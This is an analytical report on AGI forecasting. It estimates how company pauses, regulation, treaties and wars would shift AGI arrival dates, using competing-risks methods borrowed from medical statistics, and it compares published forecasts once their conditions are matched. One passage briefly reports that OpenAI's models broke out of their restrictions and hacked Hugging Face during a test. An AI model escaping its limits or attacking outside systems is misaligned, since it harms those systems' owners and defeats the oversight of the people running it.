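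*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Amodei published his essay a day later. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but in loose terms. *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* (Kanchwala) reports that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

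By the end of November, no agreement had followed. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Part of the obstacle is legal, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support.

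The federal government has offered little support for a halt. President Trump refused to put brakes on AI and vowed never to "stifle" it, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but doesn't limit the speed of development. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might help with a later agreement but doesn't restrict anyone.

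Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Lotz finds that calls for restrictions are growing and expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, and a law passed before then would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

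There were three training pauses during the year and none of the longer halts. The three pauses make further ones close to certain. The absence of longer halts is weaker evidence, because even if an agreement, a strict law or a treaty had a 10% chance each year, nine years in ten would pass without one.

### Whether a halt becomes likelier as AI advances

The timing of the pauses suggests that companies respond to harm. OpenAI paused twice, both times after its models had broken out of their restrictions. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes people growing far more alarmed as they learned how OpenAI's models had come to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July.

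More capable AI also seems to make a slowdown more likely. Amodei says he changed his mind about slowing down partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Anthropic's November delay fits this pattern. It followed no incident, but the company decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) than it had at the time.

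This evidence is still thin. It covers two companies over four months, and the president didn't change position along with the executives. AI became more capable and did more damage over the same period, so we can't tell which of the two changed the executives' positions.

Competition makes a halt less likely. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The company did pause nine months later, but by then it was arguably in the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

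Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day the delay was announced, less than two weeks after they began trading. But a broker recommended the stock and an index provider added it on the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of how shareholders would view a year-long pause.

Rivalry with China is probably the stronger obstacle to a long halt. Amodei supports slowing down but still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 that focus mainly on whether the US keeps its advantage in computing power. Anyone who believes the winner of this race will dominate the world has more to lose from a halt as AI gets closer to making that possible.

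Both forces therefore strengthen as AI improves. Harm and rapid progress seem to make companies pause more often, while competition seems to limit how long each pause can last. A six-week pause would use up a large share of a lead of a few months, and a company that stopped alone for a year would expect to lose its place. A report summarized by Fudan University similarly concludes that a single laboratory's pause would accomplish much less than a joint one, and that a meaningful pause needs well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same verified conditions.

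Governments could remove that limit, but they are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. If AI research speeds up as he expects, AGI could arrive while a treaty is still being negotiated. The AI Futures Project makes a related point about waiting to slow down until AI can do all of a company's coding. By the time everyone agrees that AI has reached that stage, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

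If the chance of a halt rises as AGI approaches, an average yearly rate will understate the risk in the last year or two before AGI and overstate it earlier.

### One group, a fast forecast and a slow scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026, its proposals for slowing the US down on 5 August, and its updated forecasts on 16 August. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028, and he told 80,000 Hours that his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. A reader comparing those dates with superintelligence in 2040 might conclude that the group had changed its mind twice in six weeks.

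But the August forecasts assume full technical speed, while the 2040 date assumes that the US and Chinese governments agree to slow down. In the scenario, superintelligence would have come in 2030 without the agreement. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kokotajlo has said it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen, and Mowshowitz quotes this remark with approval in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

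A claim that the scenario is likely would contradict the forecasts. But the scenario's authors see only a 5% to 20% chance that "Plan A", its agreement between the US and China, or something like it will happen, according to 80,000 Hours, which recorded its interview at the end of July. They therefore think AI will probably not follow the path to 2040.

### Numbers for each kind of halt

The 5% to 20% range is a useful but rough starting point. Six people wrote the scenario, all close to the subject and in favour of the plan. "Something like it" could cover a treaty with far fewer provisions, and the range has no closing date, so it is not the probability of such a treaty by 2032. Kokotajlo has also changed his estimate since publishing the plan, as Lawfare noted when it interviewed him.

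The table below gives a reasoned range for AGI by the end of 2032, in futures where AGI would otherwise arrive by then. Its cells work like those in section 4's table, except that the chances cover all six years. The second number in each cell uses the forecaster from section 4, who gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2032, including 10 points for 2032 itself. A one-year delay pushes those 10 points past the deadline, which is 20% of the 50. A six-week delay pushes back a little over one point, or about 2%.

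| Kind of halt | Delay to AGI | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses by single companies | Weeks, up to three months in total | 100% × 1% = 1% | 100% × 2% = 2% | 100% × 5% = 5% |
| Slowdown agreed among companies | About a year | 2% × 20% = 0.4% | 5% × 20% = 1% | 15% × 20% = 3% |
| Binding US limit, strict enough to cost a year | About a year | 5% × 20% = 1% | 15% × 20% = 3% | 35% × 20% = 7% |
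| International moratorium | Five years or more | 2% × 90% = 1.8% | 7% × 90% = 6.3% | 20% × 90% = 18% |
| Any of these | | About 4% | About 12% | About 30% |
| Equivalent yearly chance | | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |

The chances given for each halt are judgements, except the 20% for a moratorium, which is the top of the range for Plan A. The low and middle figures for a moratorium are lower than the plan's supporters might choose, because both governments would have to agree and build a verification system within six years. A slowdown agreed among companies has a lower estimate than a national limit because the companies face the legal obstacle and had produced nothing by November, despite public support from three chief executives. The 35% for a strict US limit is based on the assumption that a serious accident or a new president in 2029 changes federal policy.

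The middle figure of 2% a year is close to the 1.8% implied by the 30% chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave to regulation delaying AGI past their 2043 deadline. The similarity doesn't confirm either figure, because they were judging a later deadline and made their estimate in 2023, when no leading company had paused its training for safety and few politicians had heard of superintelligence.

The moratorium accounts for about half of the middle total, even though it is less likely than a strict US limit, because it lasts much longer. The total therefore depends mainly on the chance of a US-China agreement. Raising the chance of a strict US limit from 15% to 30% would add only about 3 points.

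For someone who expects AGI in 2028 and sets a nearer deadline of the end of that year, a one-year slowdown would push nearly every arrival past the deadline, so the 20% in the table would be far too low. But a strict law or a treaty would also be less likely to come in time, because it would have to take effect within two years and under a president who opposes both.

Which rows apply to a forecast depends on how its condition is worded. The AI Futures Project's August condition rules out every kind of halt in the table, including the pauses that companies have already made. Its November condition rules out only the last three kinds, for which the middle estimate is about 10%. A forecast conditional only on "no catastrophe" rules out none of the four, so none of the table's probabilities should be subtracted from it.

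## Converting a conditional forecast into an unconditional one

The two-case sum in section 1 works for a single date. For a whole curve, the timing of an interruption also matters, since a war in 2029 can delay AGI that would have arrived in 2030 but not AGI that arrived in 2027.

Let T be the date when AGI would arrive if nothing interrupted the work, and let D be the delay that a derailing event causes. The chance that AGI has arrived by date t is

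P(arrival by t) = P(T ≤ t, and no derailing event before T) + P(a derailing event before T, and T + D ≤ t).

The sum adds the probability that AGI arrives by t without delay to the probability that it is delayed but still arrives by t. Section 1 used "derailing" only for events that push AGI past a chosen deadline. Here it means any event that delays AGI by D years, and the formula determines which deadlines AGI then misses.

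### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. Uninterrupted AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030, 7.5% in 2031 and again in 2032, 5% in each year from 2033 to 2035, and 2.4% in each year from 2036 to 2040. That adds up to 55% by the end of 2032 and 82% by the end of 2040. The risk of a derailing event is 4% a year, and each one costs five years. (Sections 4 and 5 explain where realistic risks come from.)

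The calculation goes year by year. To keep it simple, suppose that a derailing event in the year AGI was due always comes first. An arrival due in 2027 then needs one quiet year, which has a 96% chance, so its 10 points shrink to 9.6. An arrival due in 2028 needs two quiet years, and 0.96² is 92.2%, so its 10 points shrink to 9.2. Continuing to 2032 gives

9.6 + 9.2 + 8.8 + 8.5 + 6.1 + 5.9 = 48.1%.

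The only delayed arrivals that still occur by the end of 2032 are those due in 2027 and delayed by a catastrophe that same year. They add 10% × 4%, or 0.4 percentage points, which brings the total to 48.5%.

| By the end of | No interruptions | 4% yearly risk, five-year delay | 4% yearly risk, permanent derailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| 2030 | 40% | 36% | 36% |
| 2032 | 55% | 49% | 48% |
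| 2035 | 70% | 63% | 59% |
| 2040 | 82% | 77% | 66% |

The median moves from spring 2032 to spring 2033. The date by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving slips by two or three months, and the 75% date slips by about two years, from early 2038 to early 2040. Later dates slip more because they leave more years in which something can go wrong first.

The correction is 1 percentage point in 2028, about 6.5 points in 2032 and just over 7 in 2035. It then falls below 5 by 2040, as AGI arrives in scenarios where derailment had only delayed it. It keeps growing only if derailment is permanent, in which case it reaches 16 points by 2040.

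The next table varies the risk and the delay. Each cell gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2032, then by the end of 2040. Without interruptions, these chances would be 55% and 82%.

| Yearly risk | Two-year delay | Five-year delay | Permanent | Median with a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54%, 81% | 53%, 81% | 53%, 78% | 2032 |
| 4% | 52%, 80% | 49%, 77% | 48%, 66% | 2033 |
| 10% | 48%, 78% | 40%, 73% | 39%, 49% | 2035 |

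A five-year delay and a permanent derailment have nearly the same effect on a 2032 forecast, so a forecaster should focus on estimating the yearly risk of such an event. For 2040, the length of the delay matters at least as much as the yearly risk. If that risk is 10%, a two-year delay lowers the 2040 forecast by 4 percentage points and a permanent derailment lowers it by 33.

Events can delay AGI by different amounts, so it is safer to calculate a probability for each delay and take the weighted average than to average the delays first. If half of the events delayed AGI by two years and the other half delayed it permanently, the probability of AGI by 2040 with a 4% annual chance of an event would be 73%, halfway between 80% for two-year delays and 66% for permanent ones.

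The formula also allows for only one derailing event. If another could occur during the extra five years, and each new event added five more, the 77% for 2040 would fall to about 75%. The difference is larger when the risk is high.

The risk can vary from year to year. Suppose it is 1% in 2027 and 2028, 4% in 2029, and 6% in each of the next three years, which adds up to the same total as 4% every year. The 2032 figure rises from 49% to 50%, because more of the arrivals happen before the years of highest risk.

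### How long a delay lasts

As section 5 explained, the delay can be shorter than the halt that causes it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company over the 18 months between the automated coder and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The company's computing power doubles every six months, whether or not it is doing research. If it starts a year late, it can follow its original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

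Gan assumes the company puts the spare computing power into safety work, so every milestone arrives exactly a year late. A company that went back to using half its computing power for research would partly catch up. By his equations, a twelve-month pause would then delay AGI by about five months if quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research.

A war that shuts chip factories can delay AGI for longer than the war lasts, because computing power stops growing or grows slowly, and building replacement factories takes years after the fighting ends. A forecaster might reasonably assume that a one-year halt delays AGI by six months and a one-year war delays it by four years.

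### The same problem in medicine

Medical statisticians have long dealt with this problem. In a study of how often a disease returns, some patients will die of something else first. Statisticians call such a death a competing event because it makes the outcome they are studying impossible. A common method drops these patients from the count when they die and assumes they would have relapsed at the same rate as everyone else.

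According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, people have interpreted the result as the probability in an ideal world where the other events do not exist. A no-derailment forecast of AGI is the same kind of probability. The problem with using this kind of probability for the real world is easiest to see in the long run. *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (2018) points out that the method implicitly assumes that every patient eventually has the event, "possibly after death".

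*Estimating and comparing adverse event probabilities* (2020) includes a proof that the ideal-world probability is never lower than the real one. The real probability is the sum of the relapse rates at each moment, each weighted by the chance that the patient has neither relapsed nor died by then. The ideal-world probability uses the same rates but weights them by the chance that the patient hasn't relapsed, which can't be smaller. The proof applies to AGI only if interruptions do nothing except block or delay it. If a war sped AGI up, a possibility raised in section 4, the unconditional probability could be higher than the conditional one.

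*Competing Risks* (2025) shows that the relative overestimate equals the chance that a competing event comes first. In the invented example, with permanent derailment, a competing event comes first for about one in eight of the arrivals due by 2032 and one in five of those due by 2040.

When both risks are constant there is a closed formula, which helps when a forecaster has published only one point on her curve. With a yearly arrival rate a and a yearly derailing rate b,

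P(arrival by t) = a / (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t)).

A 55% chance over six years corresponds to a = 0.133, and a 4% yearly risk corresponds to b = 0.041. The formula then gives 50%, compared with 48% from the year-by-year sum that assumes derailment is permanent. Most of the difference comes from the simplification about events in the year of arrival. The formula is adapted from medicine, where patients who have died don't relapse later, so it leaves out delayed arrivals.

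### Common errors

The formula gives 49% for 2032 and 77% for 2040. The shortcut of multiplying each point on the conditional curve by the chance that no derailing event happens by that date gives lower figures. If the chance of such an event is 4% a year, the chance of avoiding one is 78% over six years and 56% over fourteen, so the shortcut gives 55% × 78% = 43% for 2032 and 82% × 56% = 46% for 2040.

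The 46% figure is too low for two reasons. The larger error is requiring all fourteen years to be free of catastrophe even if AGI arrives in 2027, although a war in 2036 could not delay it. Counting only the years before arrival raises the figure to 66%. The calculation also treats a delayed arrival as no arrival, and correcting this raises the figure to 77%.

*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines the real-world probability as that of having the event by a given time and "not experiencing a competing risk event by this time". This is correct if a competing event counts only when it comes first. A reader who counts every war up to 2040, including wars after AGI, makes the larger mistake and gets 46%.

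Treating a delay as permanent introduces little error when the delay would last past the deadline, which is why the 48% and 49% for 2032 are so similar. The error becomes substantial over decades, which is why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave lower derailment odds for 2100 than for 2043.

A forecaster can also discount the same risk twice. The yearly risks in sections 4 and 5 already include the chance that an event delays AGI past 2032, so using them in the formula with a five-year delay would count that delay again. They belong in the permanent version of the formula, and only for a 2032 deadline. The two middle estimates combine to 4.7% a year, which lowers the forecast from 55% to 47%.

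Shocks already in the data cause a similar problem. Suppose a modeller fits a trend to six years in which disruptions delayed the field by two months. The trend is about 3% slower than undisturbed progress would have been, so a forecast of AGI in six years already includes about two months of delay. Adding two more months for the same sort of disruption counts it twice. The modeller can avoid this by applying the formula only to events larger than any in the fitted years. For example, a trend fitted through November 2026 already reflects some of the delay from short pauses at single companies, but a treaty or a war over Taiwan still needs a correction.

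Allyn-Feuer and Sanders come close to counting the same chip shortage twice. They cite the carmakers' shortage as evidence that the world can't expand chip production quickly, then separately lower their forecast for the risk of a pandemic, partly because Covid-19 disrupted the chip supply. The overlap is probably small, since they use the carmakers' shortage mainly to show how long it takes to build factories and tools.

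### When fast progress makes a halt likelier

The worked example assumed that the risk of derailment does not depend on how fast AI is improving. That may be roughly right for a natural pandemic, but it is doubtful for a policy halt, which governments and companies are more likely to want when AI is advancing fast enough to frighten them.

A second invented example shows the effect. In half of all possible worlds, AI progress is fast, and AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody halts it. In the other half, progress is slow and the chance is 20%. A halt has a 40% chance in fast worlds and a 5% chance in slow ones, and any halt rules out AGI by 2030. Out of 100 worlds, this gives:

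| | Halt | No halt, AGI by 2030 | No halt, no AGI by 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast worlds | 20 | 24 | 6 | 50 |
| Slow worlds | 2.5 | 9.5 | 38 | 50 |
| All worlds | 22.5 | 33.5 | 44 | 100 |

A forecaster who assumes AI progress continues at full speed ignores the halts and gives a 50% probability of AGI by 2030, the average of 80% and 20%. The unconditional probability is about 34%, because AGI arrives by 2030 in 33.5 of the 100 worlds. The probability conditional on no halt is about 43%, because AGI arrives by then in 33.5 of the 77.5 worlds without one.

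The unconditional probability of AGI is 43% multiplied by the 77.5% chance of no halt, because 43% is the share of worlds without a halt that reach AGI. A reader who has the full-speed 50% will probably multiply that by 77.5% instead and get 39%, which is 5 points too high.

### Observing that no halt occurred, and supposing that none could

Both 50% and 43% are answers to the question "how likely is AGI by 2030 if there is no halt?" The answer is 43% for someone who learns that no halt happened. Halts are rarer in slow worlds, so this news is mild evidence that progress was slow, and it lowers the chance of being in a fast world from 50% to 39%. Someone who instead supposes that no halt was possible learns nothing about how fast AI is improving, so her answer is 50%.

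The two procedures treat the 22.5 worlds with a halt differently. If we observe that no halt occurred, we discard those worlds and scale up the rest, which removes mostly fast worlds. If we suppose that no halt could occur, we keep them and change only the halt, so the 20 halted fast worlds become fast worlds without one. Philosophers call the second procedure imaging. Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* shows that in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are both imaging probabilities and conditional probabilities. So both numbers can correctly be called "conditional", but a reader can't tell from that word which one she has.

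Medical statistics makes a similar distinction. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) gives two definitions of a patient's risk, one in which competing events happen as they do in life and one in which they are treated as censoring, which amounts to assuming they don't happen. A no-derailment forecast of AGI corresponds to the second definition.

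The same difference arises in conditional prediction markets, which cancel all bets if a stated condition fails. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight argues that such markets give only conditional probabilities, which don't show what causes what. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* gives the example of an imaginary law and sales of Crocs. If the president would pass the law only after early signs of booming sales, people would buy more Crocs in worlds with the law, even if the law had no effect on anyone. The table shows the same problem, with a halt in place of the law and AI progress in place of sales. A market on AGI by 2030 that cancelled its bets after a halt should trade near 43%.

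In most published conditional AGI forecasts, the forecaster supposes that the condition holds rather than treating it as evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project supposes full technical speed for its August dates, and its models don't use the absence of a halt as evidence about AI. AI Impacts likewise told its respondents to "assume" undisrupted science. Some respondents may have treated this as evidence, but it seems unlikely that many did.

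To convert a conditional forecast, a reader needs the chance of a halt in worlds where AGI would otherwise have arrived by the forecast date. The overall chance of a halt, 22.5% in the example, is too low. AGI would have arrived by 2030 in 40 fast worlds and 10 slow ones, and halts stop 16 of the fast worlds and 0.5 of the slow ones, or 33% of the 50. The correct unconditional forecast is therefore 50% × 0.67, or 34%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated this kind of conditional probability when they raised their odds of war and regulation for a world already on course for transformative AGI.

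In a comment on the AI Futures Project's August post, one reader wished for a second group that would publish regular updates on governance and policy. Such a group would be more useful if it estimated the chance of a halt separately for fast and slow progress, because readers given a single figure would arrive at the 39% again.

Simple multiplication can also give a figure that is too low. A collapse in AI investment is more likely when AI disappoints than when it advances quickly. If the chances in the table were swapped, so that an interruption had a 5% chance in fast worlds and a 40% chance in slow ones, the full-speed figure would still be 50% and simple multiplication would still give 39%. But the unconditional figure would be 44%, because interruptions would fall mostly on worlds where AGI wasn't coming by 2030 anyway. If a forecaster combines halts and depressions into one yearly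 risk, the two errors may partly cancel, but she can't know by how much.

No data can settle how strongly the chance of a halt is linked to the speed of AI progress. If a treaty stops AI development in 2029, nobody will ever know when AGI would have arrived without it. According to *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, this is why the assumption that the two risks are independent can't be tested even in medicine, where researchers can follow thousands of patients. AI has only one history, so the chances of a halt in fast and slow worlds have to come from judgement. The four months of company pauses in 2026 are thin support for any particular pair of estimates.

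Supposing that an interruption couldn't happen also takes more care than it seems to. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* argues that imagining a world without competing events is often impossible or uninformative, and that defining one requires specifying an intervention that would prevent them. A world where war over Taiwan is impossible is harder to specify than one where a government leaves AI companies alone, because whatever removed the danger of war might also change who can buy advanced chips and how urgently the United States and China compete. A forecast that assumes away every catastrophe therefore leaves much of its imagined world unspecified, while one that assumes away regulation is fairly clear.

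## Comparing published forecasts once their assumptions are matched

Four well-known recent forecasts put AGI, or something close to it, anywhere from 2027 to 2050. The AI Futures Project's date is the earliest, followed by those of Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Only some of these forecasts leave out wars and halts, and correcting for this difference mostly pushes the dates further apart.

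### What each date refers to

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone covers only AI research. Their "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, is closer to AGI, and their August charts use it as the definition of AGI. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The midpoint of that range is 50%, which puts the median at about the end of 2027.

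The group reached its 2027 date for the AI researcher by several routes. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Figures from Anthropic on how much of its research AI has automated point to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate of current progress. These dates span well over a year. All the methods extend technical trends, and none accounts for a war or a treaty.

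The February figure is "conditioned" on AI already speeding up progress 1.7 times. Unlike the assumption that nothing halts progress, this condition concerns the present, and METR's measurement is evidence for it. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. A reader who doubts the 1.7 should adjust the date for that, then allow separately for a halt.

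On 26 July 2026, the Metaculus median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The AI Impacts date of 2042 is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050.

### Converting the four medians

The year-by-year sum in section 6 needs a forecast's whole curve. When only the median is available and lies some years off, a shortcut comes close:

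shift in the median ≈ years until the median × yearly risk × length of the delay.

The invented curve in Section 6 had a median about 5.3 years away. With a 4% yearly risk of a five-year delay, the shortcut moves the median by 5.3 × 0.04 × 5, or 1.1 years, compared with one year using the full sum. At a 10% risk, both methods give a shift of about 2.7 years.

The conversions below use yearly risks of 1%, 4% and 10%, and assume each interruption causes a five-year delay. The low, middle and high totals from sections 4 and 5 were 1.3%, 4.7% and 15%, but those rates apply only to a 2032 deadline. The low and middle rates are close enough to reuse. The high rate describes a bad case for the next six years, and a risk that high seems unlikely to continue for sixteen.

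The AI Impacts median is about fifteen and a half years away. The shortcut shifts it by about nine months at the low risk, three years at the middle risk and nearly eight years at the high risk. The eight-year shift implies one or two five-year interruptions before 2042, so it is best treated as an upper limit. The survey's wording leaves it unclear whether respondents set aside a policy halt (section 3). If their forecasts already allow for halts, the adjustment only needs to cover wars, pandemics and depressions, and section 4's middle rate of 2.7% gives a shift of about two years.

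The Metaculus median needs no adjustment because the question is unconditional. The panel's answers also already allow for interruptions, so its median changes only to include the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100. This puts the panel's overall median at about 2056, whatever risk of war is assumed.

The shortcut fails for the AI Futures Project's forecast because its date is so near. A five-year delay is longer than most of the spread in the forecast, so counting the lost probability directly is simpler. Suppose TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a typical arrival in that window faces ten months of risk. At 4% a year, interruptions remove about 1.7 of the 50 percentage points. If the cumulative probability rises 3 points a month, the median moves about two weeks later.

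A war over Taiwan in 2027 would probably change this date even less. An essay in a single-author series from MIRI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, originally described supply problems around Taiwan slowing AI by September 2027. The author largely withdrew this after the researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that disrupted chip production takes time to slow AI down.

A policy halt could matter much more, because halts are more likely in the futures where AI advances fastest. If a halt prevented one in five of the arrivals otherwise due by the end of 2027, the chance of arrival by then would fall from 50% to 40%, and the median would move back by more than three months. Even a short pause would be much longer than the two-week correction. Twenty days after the forecast appeared, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until at least January, and its pace had been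 the main evidence for the forecast.

| Forecast | Milestone | Answers from | Condition | Published median | Unconditional median at low, middle and high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | About the end of 2027 | Later by days, two weeks, six weeks |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system": a list of tests, including a robot assembling a model car | July 2026 | None | October 2032 | October 2032 in each case |
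| AI Impacts | HLMI: every task done better and more cheaply than by people | December 2024 | No major negative disruption to science | 2042 | 2043, 2045, 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in mainly non-physical jobs | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 | About 2056 in each case |

### Why the gaps grow

Converting a conditional forecast to an unconditional one normally moves its date later. This narrows the gap between two forecasts if the conditional one is earlier and widens it if the conditional one is later. The AI Impacts survey is conditional, and its date is nine years later than that of Metaculus, which is unconditional. At the middle risk, conversion widens the gap to twelve years. The assumption of undisrupted science therefore can't explain why the AI researchers gave a later date than the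 Metaculus forecasters, who didn't assume this.

| Pair | Published gap | Gap after conversion (middle risk) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project and Metaculus | 5 years | 5 years |
| Metaculus and AI Impacts | 9 years | 12 years |
| AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute | 8 years | 11 years |
| AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute | 22 years | 28 years |

The second and third rows depend on the assumed risk because both include the AI Impacts date. At a risk of 10% a year, the AI Impacts median moves to 2050. The gap to Metaculus then grows to about seventeen years, while the gap to the panel shrinks to six, less than the published eight.

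The first row depends on the direction of the conversion. Adding interruptions to the AI Futures Project's forecast moves it by weeks, because little can go wrong in a year. Taking them out of the Metaculus forecast, to put both on the condition of no interruption, moves it about a year earlier at the middle risk, because its forecasters expect six more years in which something could go wrong. The gap is then nearer four years. The condition therefore explains somewhere between two weeks and a year of the five, and a comparison should state which footing it uses. (The second figure assumes that Metaculus forecasters did allow for interruptions at about the middle rate, which nobody has checked.)

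### Definitions, old answers and disagreement

Definitions differ in scope, required skill and who must have the system. HLMI covers physical work, and so does the Metaculus question, although its only physical component is a single robot task. TED-AI and the panel's AGI mostly or wholly cover desk work. The panel's system must be for sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, while TED-AI counts once a company has it internally.

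The best way to see how much a definition matters is to compare one group's answers to two questions with different definitions. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of June 2028 for "weakly general AI", more than four years before their date for the harder question. In the AI Impacts survey, changing "every task" to "every occupation" moves the date by 56 years, more than any plausible risk of war or regulation does.

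The definitions make the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's harder to explain, because the AI Futures Project expects a harder milestone to be reached sooner. Its system must outperform the top experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher bar than the panel's requirement of outperforming the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of them. A system that reached the AI Futures Project's milestone would meet most of the panel's requirements on skill, and would then need only a price, a seller and the agreement of most panelists. Those might take a year or several years, but not 28, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

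The age of the answers matters most for the AI Impacts survey. Its HLMI date moved five years earlier between October 2023 and December 2024. At that pace, researchers asked in November 2026 would have given about 2034. This is a guess from two points, and the series doesn't move smoothly (it shifted by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in the next round). But the age of the answers could easily account for eight of the twelve years between the survey and Metaculus, and the difference in definitions could explain some of the rest.

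Even a few months between forecasts can matter. Metaculus's forecast of October 2032 is from July, before METR's report on Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman AI researcher was the end of 2028 and Lifland's was about 2030. Both medians have since moved to 2027, so comparing the Metaculus date with their August forecasts rather than their current ones would narrow the gap by one to three years.

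Neither explanation accounts for the gap between AI Impacts and the panel. The survey's answers are sixteen months older than the panel's, and its milestone includes physical work. Both differences should make its date later, yet its converted date is eleven years earlier. The two groups may disagree, since the panel includes economists and professional forecasters as well as AI scientists. The wording of the questions may also be responsible. In the 2023 survey, asking for years instead of probabilities moved the 50% point by seventeen years, so an eleven-year gap between two different questionnaires is not firm evidence of different beliefs.

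People who accept the same condition still disagree about the evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argues that AI does far worse on real work than on benchmarks, using data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. Inside OpenAI, the length of research task that AI could handle with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would suggest. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released figures in the same detail, whereas the AI Futures Project's revision relies mainly on METR's estimate for Anthropic. Both could be right about the companies they looked at. If Anthropic is well ahead, its pace matters more for the date of the first AGI, and comparable data from Anthropic would do more to resolve the disagreement than any adjustment for war.

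### Mixed conditions in and around the AI 2027 chart

The timing supplement to *AI 2027* put several forecasters' curves for the superhuman coder on one chart, under a heading that excluded government slowdowns. The final medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* gave three reasons for its later date: bottlenecks in research, commercial incentives at the leading companies, and government intervention. Lifland's own adjustment was mainly for faults in his model. So the forecasters probably disagree partly because their curves include different causes of delay.

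FutureSearch didn't give a figure for intervention, but the shortcut gives a rough estimate of its effect. Lifland's median was about five years away. If policy halts occur at section 5's middle rate of 2% a year and each causes a five-year delay, counting them would move his median six months later. The high rate of 6% would move it a year and a half later. Unless FutureSearch thought intervention very likely, most of the two-year gap came from its other two reasons.

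Commercial incentives can slow AI down by leading a company to use its computing power for products instead of research. This delay involves no catastrophe or government order, and arguably no "self-imposed slowdown" either. The April 2025 condition allows for it, but the August 2026 condition, full technical speed, would exclude it.

"Government intervention" can also mean several things, including pressure for fewer safety restrictions. In FutureSearch's account of early 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon threatened to use emergency powers to make it remove safety restrictions. A judge blocked the designation. FutureSearch moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031 and wondered whether this kind of friction would slow development much.

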